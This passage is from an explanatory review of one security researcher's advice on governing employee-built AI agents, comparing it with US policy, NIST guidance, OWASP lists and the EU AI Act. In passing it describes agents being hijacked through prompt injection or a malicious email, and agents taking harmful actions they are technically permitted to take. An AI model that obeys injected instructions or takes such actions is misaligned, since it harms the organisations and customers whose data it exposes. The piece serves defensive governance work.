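An inventory of agents stops nothing by itself, and Underkoffler presents it only as the starting point for ownership, correction and monitoring. Even so, her maxim that "you can't govern what you can't see" is too strong, because some controls don't need an inventory. An administrator can switch off company-wide sharing across a platform and protect records behind agents that nobody has listed. The inventory is more useful for working out whom such a change would hurt and for correcting permissions that differ from agent to agent.

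Discovery will also miss agents outside the platforms a company monitors, so Underkoffler recommends searching beyond the low-code platforms. Each new source takes work, and in 2024 Microsoft was still extending its programme to Power BI, Salesforce and ServiceNow. In the abstract for an October 2026 talk, Ben Verschaeren of Sophos, a security company, describes sales engineers, analysts and product managers building internal tools that were almost entirely invisible to its security teams.

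Tokens help with part of this gap. If an employee connects an outside assistant to the company's Salesforce account, Salesforce records the connection, but pasting customer data into the assistant leaves no such record. Zenity's checklist sensibly suggests measuring progress by comparing the agents already in the inventory with those that staff discover only reactively. If most of the agents involved in incidents are missing from the inventory, the company's search for agents is poor.

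Another objection is that an agent can do damage without breaking any rule. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* acknowledges that an agent can work as designed and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, whose wording closely follows Underkoffler's post for Zenity, adds that the most damaging cases often involve permitted actions. Underkoffler's answer is again to add layers of defence and monitor behaviour. That is reasonable, but in Zenity's *Why Detection?* she admitted in 2025 that methods for detecting misbehaving agents were "only just being truly developed". Until those methods are reliable, a company is safer limiting agents' power than relying on detection.

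Identity management may already do much of what she recommends. Okta also advises companies to discover and register every agent, name an owner, limit its permissions and log its actions, and presents this as an extension of the identity systems its customers already have. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic AI Security* similarly proposes treating agents as privileged machine identities, with formal steps for setting them up and retiring them. Underkoffler thinks agents are more like human users than like ordinary applications, and her colleague Cinthia Portugal argues on Zenity's blog that identity controls don't cover the risk. Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Zenity are all promoting their own products.

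The problem with the sales agent is mainly identity, and requiring each user to sign in would solve it. But an agent that obeys a malicious email would still pass the identity checks. A company with a working identity system could start by registering its agents there, naming their owners and stopping them from using their builders' logins. After that, behavioural monitoring matters most for agents that read text from outsiders and can also send data out or change records.

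## How does she connect these practices to standards and regulation?

Underkoffler went to Washington twice in the first half of 2025 with OpenPolicy, a coalition that connects technology companies with legislators and officials. On the first trip, the group met 11 members of Congress and their staff over two days. The agenda included AI agents, critical infrastructure, and post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers).

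In her first Washington post for Zenity, Underkoffler asked policymakers to consider a baseline security standard for the AI that the US government adopts. She thought existing policy generally lacked the foundations, including an inventory of high-value assets, which most organisations still struggle to keep. She also wanted standards to cover agents built on citizen development platforms, as secure development standards already cover code.

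She didn't say which agency should write the baseline, what it should require beyond the basics, or whether private companies should have to follow it. Part of the baseline already existed. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) told most federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year, continuing a practice that began in 2020. But these lists don't have to count individual agents, so an agency could record "answering staff questions" once even if hundreds of employee-built agents do it.

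The second trip, on 9 and 10 June, included congressional staff from both parties and officials from OMB and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's security guidance. Two days later, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on AI security. According to her *AI Agents Take DC* post for Zenity, Chairman Garbarino asked about Copilot Studio, and David Faehl of Microsoft replied that users need guardrails that make secure configurations the default. This is the closest anyone else came to discussing agents built by business users in her accounts of Washington.

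### The June 2025 executive order

On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14306 on cybersecurity. Underkoffler wrote that it contained two "pivotal directives" on AI: to focus more on managing vulnerabilities in AI systems, and to shift from content moderation to technical risk mitigation.

The first is roughly right. President Trump's order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), requires defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include AI software vulnerabilities in their existing processes for tracking and reporting flaws, but President Biden's order of January 2025 already contained that instruction. Biden's order also told agencies to prioritise research on designing secure AI systems, an instruction that Trump's order dropped. Friedman (2025), in *Trump modifies artificial intelligence taskings for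 agencies under cyber EO*, accordingly reported a cut in the directives supporting AI security.

The order doesn't mention content moderation. Underkoffler may have taken the idea from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), which describes the AI work as refocused on vulnerabilities "rather than censorship". The AI section of Biden's order was about cyber defence and secure systems, so it had no content moderation to shift away from.

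She also wrote that the order called for a "review and potential update" of two NIST publications, and expected the coming changes to help close the gap in guidance on agents. The order did more than call for a review, since it required both updates, but neither instruction concerned agents:

- SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal systems. NIST had to add guidance on deploying patches and updates securely and reliably.
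- SP 800-218 describes secure software development. NIST had to update its practices for developing and delivering software, with examples.

NIST's own summary of the work, *Executive Order 14306* (2025), includes only one AI task, which is to make datasets for cyber defence research more accessible. Better patching guidance could help the company that runs a low-code platform, but it wouldn't stop the hypothetical sales agent from showing customer records to the warehouse.

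The order supports Underkoffler's advice in a different way. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) concluded that the order hands federal cybersecurity responsibilities to industry or removes them. Companies therefore had a reason to act without waiting for the federal government, though not because new rules were coming.

### The AI Action Plan

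Underkoffler had a stronger reason to be interested in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, which attributes slow AI adoption in large organisations partly to a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards. Her group had made a similar argument to Congress. The plan also recommends that NIST lead efforts to speed up the development of national AI standards in fields such as healthcare and energy.

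Underkoffler overstated the force of the White House's AI Action Plan. In Zenity's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), she called the plan and its supporting orders "a mandate to act" and told vendors that secure-by-design was "no longer optional". The plan sets nonbinding policy goals, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) explains. Its secure-by-design passage, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes, covers safety-critical and homeland security uses. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* lists the resulting actions, which involve Defense Department frameworks and a standard for the intelligence community. Neither the passage nor these actions apply to an invoice agent at a manufacturer.

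Underkoffler may have meant that government buyers would start asking for threat modelling and access controls. That forecast is reasonable, but it would affect only companies that want to sell to those buyers.

Her post also puts three measures from the plan's innovation pillar under the wrong headings. She lists political neutrality in procurement and funding limits for heavily regulated states under international security, and NIST's productivity measurements under infrastructure. She leaves out the plan's instruction that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, which her readers might use. This change wouldn't affect the framework's advice on inventories.

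### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

Underkoffler has been more directly involved in NIST's work on a Cyber AI Profile. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing security risk, to AI. The framework's six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. She attended a workshop in April 2025 and a later working session with more than 300 participants, which she described in her *Why Detection?* post for Zenity.

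Participants in the later session gave detection much more weight than those in April. Underkoffler's theory is that agents had come into real use in the meantime, so people could now see why someone needs to watch what an agent does on a network. That may be right, but participants were also asked different questions at the two events. The later one dealt specifically with securing the components of AI systems, and it may have drawn a different mix of people. We can't tell from the change in answers which of these factors mattered.

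Asked which categories of the Govern function AI changes significantly, most participants chose ones such as Risk Management Strategy, while she argued for Organizational Context. This category covers the circumstances around security decisions, including the organisation's mission, stakeholder expectations and legal requirements. She reasoned that AI involves people who previously had little to do with risk strategy. In her view, if they haven't agreed what the company wants from AI, what return it expects and how jobs will change, the head of security has nothing to base a strategy on.

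The sales agent example supports her view, since only the business can decide whether support staff should see customer records. But her premise that AI adoption is "a top down initiative" fits employee-built agents poorly, because many start with someone trying to save an hour a week. In her later post on OWASP's agent list, she names "rank-and-file experimentation" as well as leadership mandates. For agents that start this way, the category on roles and responsibilities may matter just as much, since the first problem is often that nobody owns the agent.

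NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025 and received over 1,400 comments. At a January 2026 workshop, participants asked for more examples involving agents and raised shadow AI and insider threats posed by AI, as NIST reported afterwards. In NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a session in May, the agency considered three ways to add agents:

1. Write a separate section on them.
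2. Add agent considerations throughout the profile.
3. Add them only to the parts where agents make a distinct difference.

NIST preferred the third option, partly because it didn't want to overemphasize agents. Its proposed topics include much of what Underkoffler recommends, such as an inventory of the tools and connectors agents can reach, a unique identity for each agent, and monitoring for unexpected behaviour. None of the topics is specific to agents built by business users, although she had asked for that too.

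In May 2026 the next step was an initial public draft, followed by another workshop and a final version. NIST was also preparing control overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), it was still drafting the first overlay, for predictive AI. The agent overlay, NISTIR 8605D, was the last of four volumes planned for 2026 to early 2027. A separate NIST project on agent identity may be more useful for the sales agent, because it aims to help access systems distinguish agents from humans and link each agent's actions to a specific user.

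### Two OWASP lists

Two lists from OWASP offer finished guidance. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released on 10 December 2025 after more than a year's work and input from over 100 people. Its expert review board included representatives from NIST and the European Commission.

Underkoffler led the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do. In her Zenity post on the list, she stresses that prompt injection can redirect an agent's whole plan as well as spoil an answer. She recommends checks that block an agent when someone steers it outside its authorised scope. Applying these checks to an employee-built agent requires someone to write down its scope first.

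Two other entries are particularly useful for business-built agents. Tool Misuse covers an agent that does harm with tools it's allowed to use, and Identity and Privilege Abuse covers inherited tokens and excessive access. The entry on communication between agents matters less for a single assistant that looks up contracts. The fixes in Underkoffler's post are Zenity's, and several describe its product, so a company choosing controls should use OWASP's own document.

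Underkoffler also contributed to OWASP's separate list for citizen development, which is closer to her original subject. It covers ordinary low-code applications and AI-assisted coding as well as agents. The sales agent closely matches the list's entry on account impersonation.

To address that problem, OWASP suggests replacing the creator's login with a dedicated service account. That would make the logs clearer, but if the new account could read all the customer records, the warehouse worker would still get them. OWASP also suggests OAuth, which comes closer to solving the problem if each user has to authorise access with their own account.

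The entry on asset management failures is the closest to Underkoffler's programme. It recommends a comprehensive inventory, enforced ownership and risk tiers, but it also describes a clear inventory as "nearly impossible" because of sheer volume. A company that accepts both points would probably start with agents that handle sensitive data.

OWASP's best real case is from 2021, when the security company UpGuard found about 38 million sensitive records exposed through Microsoft Power Apps portals. Builders had turned on a data feed without knowing that a privacy setting was off by default. This supports Underkoffler's call for safe defaults, but the portals were not AI agents, and neither of OWASP's other two cases involves an agent taking actions.

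### Matching her advice to actual provisions

The table compares Underkoffler's practices with two NIST frameworks and Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. The matches were made for this reference, not by Underkoffler, and some are loose.

| Practice | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | EU AI Act, Article 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
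| Keep an inventory | GOVERN 1.6: inventory AI systems, with resources set by risk priorities | ID.AM-02: inventory software, services and systems | No explicit duty |
| Name an owner | GOVERN 2.1: document roles and responsibilities | GV.RR-02: establish and enforce roles and authorities | 26(2): assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
| Record approved uses | MAP 1.1: document intended purposes | GV.PO-01: set and enforce a security policy (loose match) | 26(1): follow the provider's instructions for use |
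| Start from safe settings and limited access | MEASURE 2.7: evaluate security and resilience (loose match) | PR.PS-01 and PR.AA-05: manage configurations and apply least privilege | No explicit duty |
| Monitor and log | MEASURE 2.4: monitor behaviour in production | DE.CM-09 and PR.PS-04: monitor software and generate logs | 26(5) and 26(6): monitor operation and keep logs under the company's control for at least six months |
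| Include agents in insider threat programmes | No direct match | DE.CM-03: monitor staff activity and technology use (loose match) | No explicit duty |

NIST recommended inventories in both its 2023 AI framework and its current Cybersecurity Framework, from 2024, before Underkoffler went to Washington. Both are relevant to an employee-built agent, which is an AI system and a piece of software. The foundations she found missing were therefore already available as voluntary guidance, but NIST hadn't supplied detail for agents, such as recording whose login an agent uses.

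Article 26 is binding law, but it covers only high-risk systems. That almost certainly excludes the sales agent but generally includes an agent that ranks job applicants, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

A company whose HR employee builds such an agent could also face heavier duties than those in Article 26. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employee could make such a change in an afternoon, using a low-code platform and some CVs. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, prepare technical documentation and assess whether the system conforms to the Act.

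These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Did the mandates arrive?

In June 2025 Underkoffler urged security leaders to secure their agents "before policy mandates arrive". Eighteen months later, the position for a company whose staff build agents is as follows:

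| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that handle personal data within its scope | Binding since 2018 |
| EU AI Act bans, such as on most emotion recognition at work | Providers and users of AI | Binding since February 2025 |
| New York's asset inventory rule | Banks, insurers and others licensed by the state's financial regulator | Binding since November 2025, with some exemptions |
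| EU AI Act duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Providers, which can include a company that builds its own customer-facing agent | Binding since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Providers and users | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST frameworks and OWASP lists | Anyone who adopts them | Voluntary, unless a contract requires them |
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | Binding since August 2025 |
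| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies and developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary for developers |

The last of these asks developers to share certain models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to Venable's *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026). An employer that builds agents on someone else's model has no model of its own to share. Zenity's *From Policy Planning to Agentic Action* notes that the US National Cybersecurity Strategy now prioritises agent security, but a strategy doesn't bind private companies either.

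The US still has no general mandate for employee-built agents, and the EU has delayed the most demanding part of its own rules. A company that hurried in 2025 to meet the EU's original deadline for high-risk systems gained 16 months it hadn't planned for. Underkoffler was right that agents would attract more official attention, but the threat of new rules was a weak reason to hurry.

Older laws are a better reason to adopt these practices. If the sales agent's records include the names and phone numbers of people in Europe, the GDPR requires the company to protect them, and showing them to the warehouse could count as a breach that the company must report within 72 hours. A New York insurer has to keep an inventory of its assets that tracks each one's owner and sensitivity, and it would be hard to argue that an agent reading policyholders' files doesn't belong in it.

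The recruitment example shows that the inventory can also help a company in the EU comply with Article 26, although the article doesn't spell this out. The company can't meet its duties for a high-risk agent if it doesn't know that an employee has built one. It has until December 2027 to find any agents that screen applicants, and the most useful thing to record first is what each agent helps to decide.
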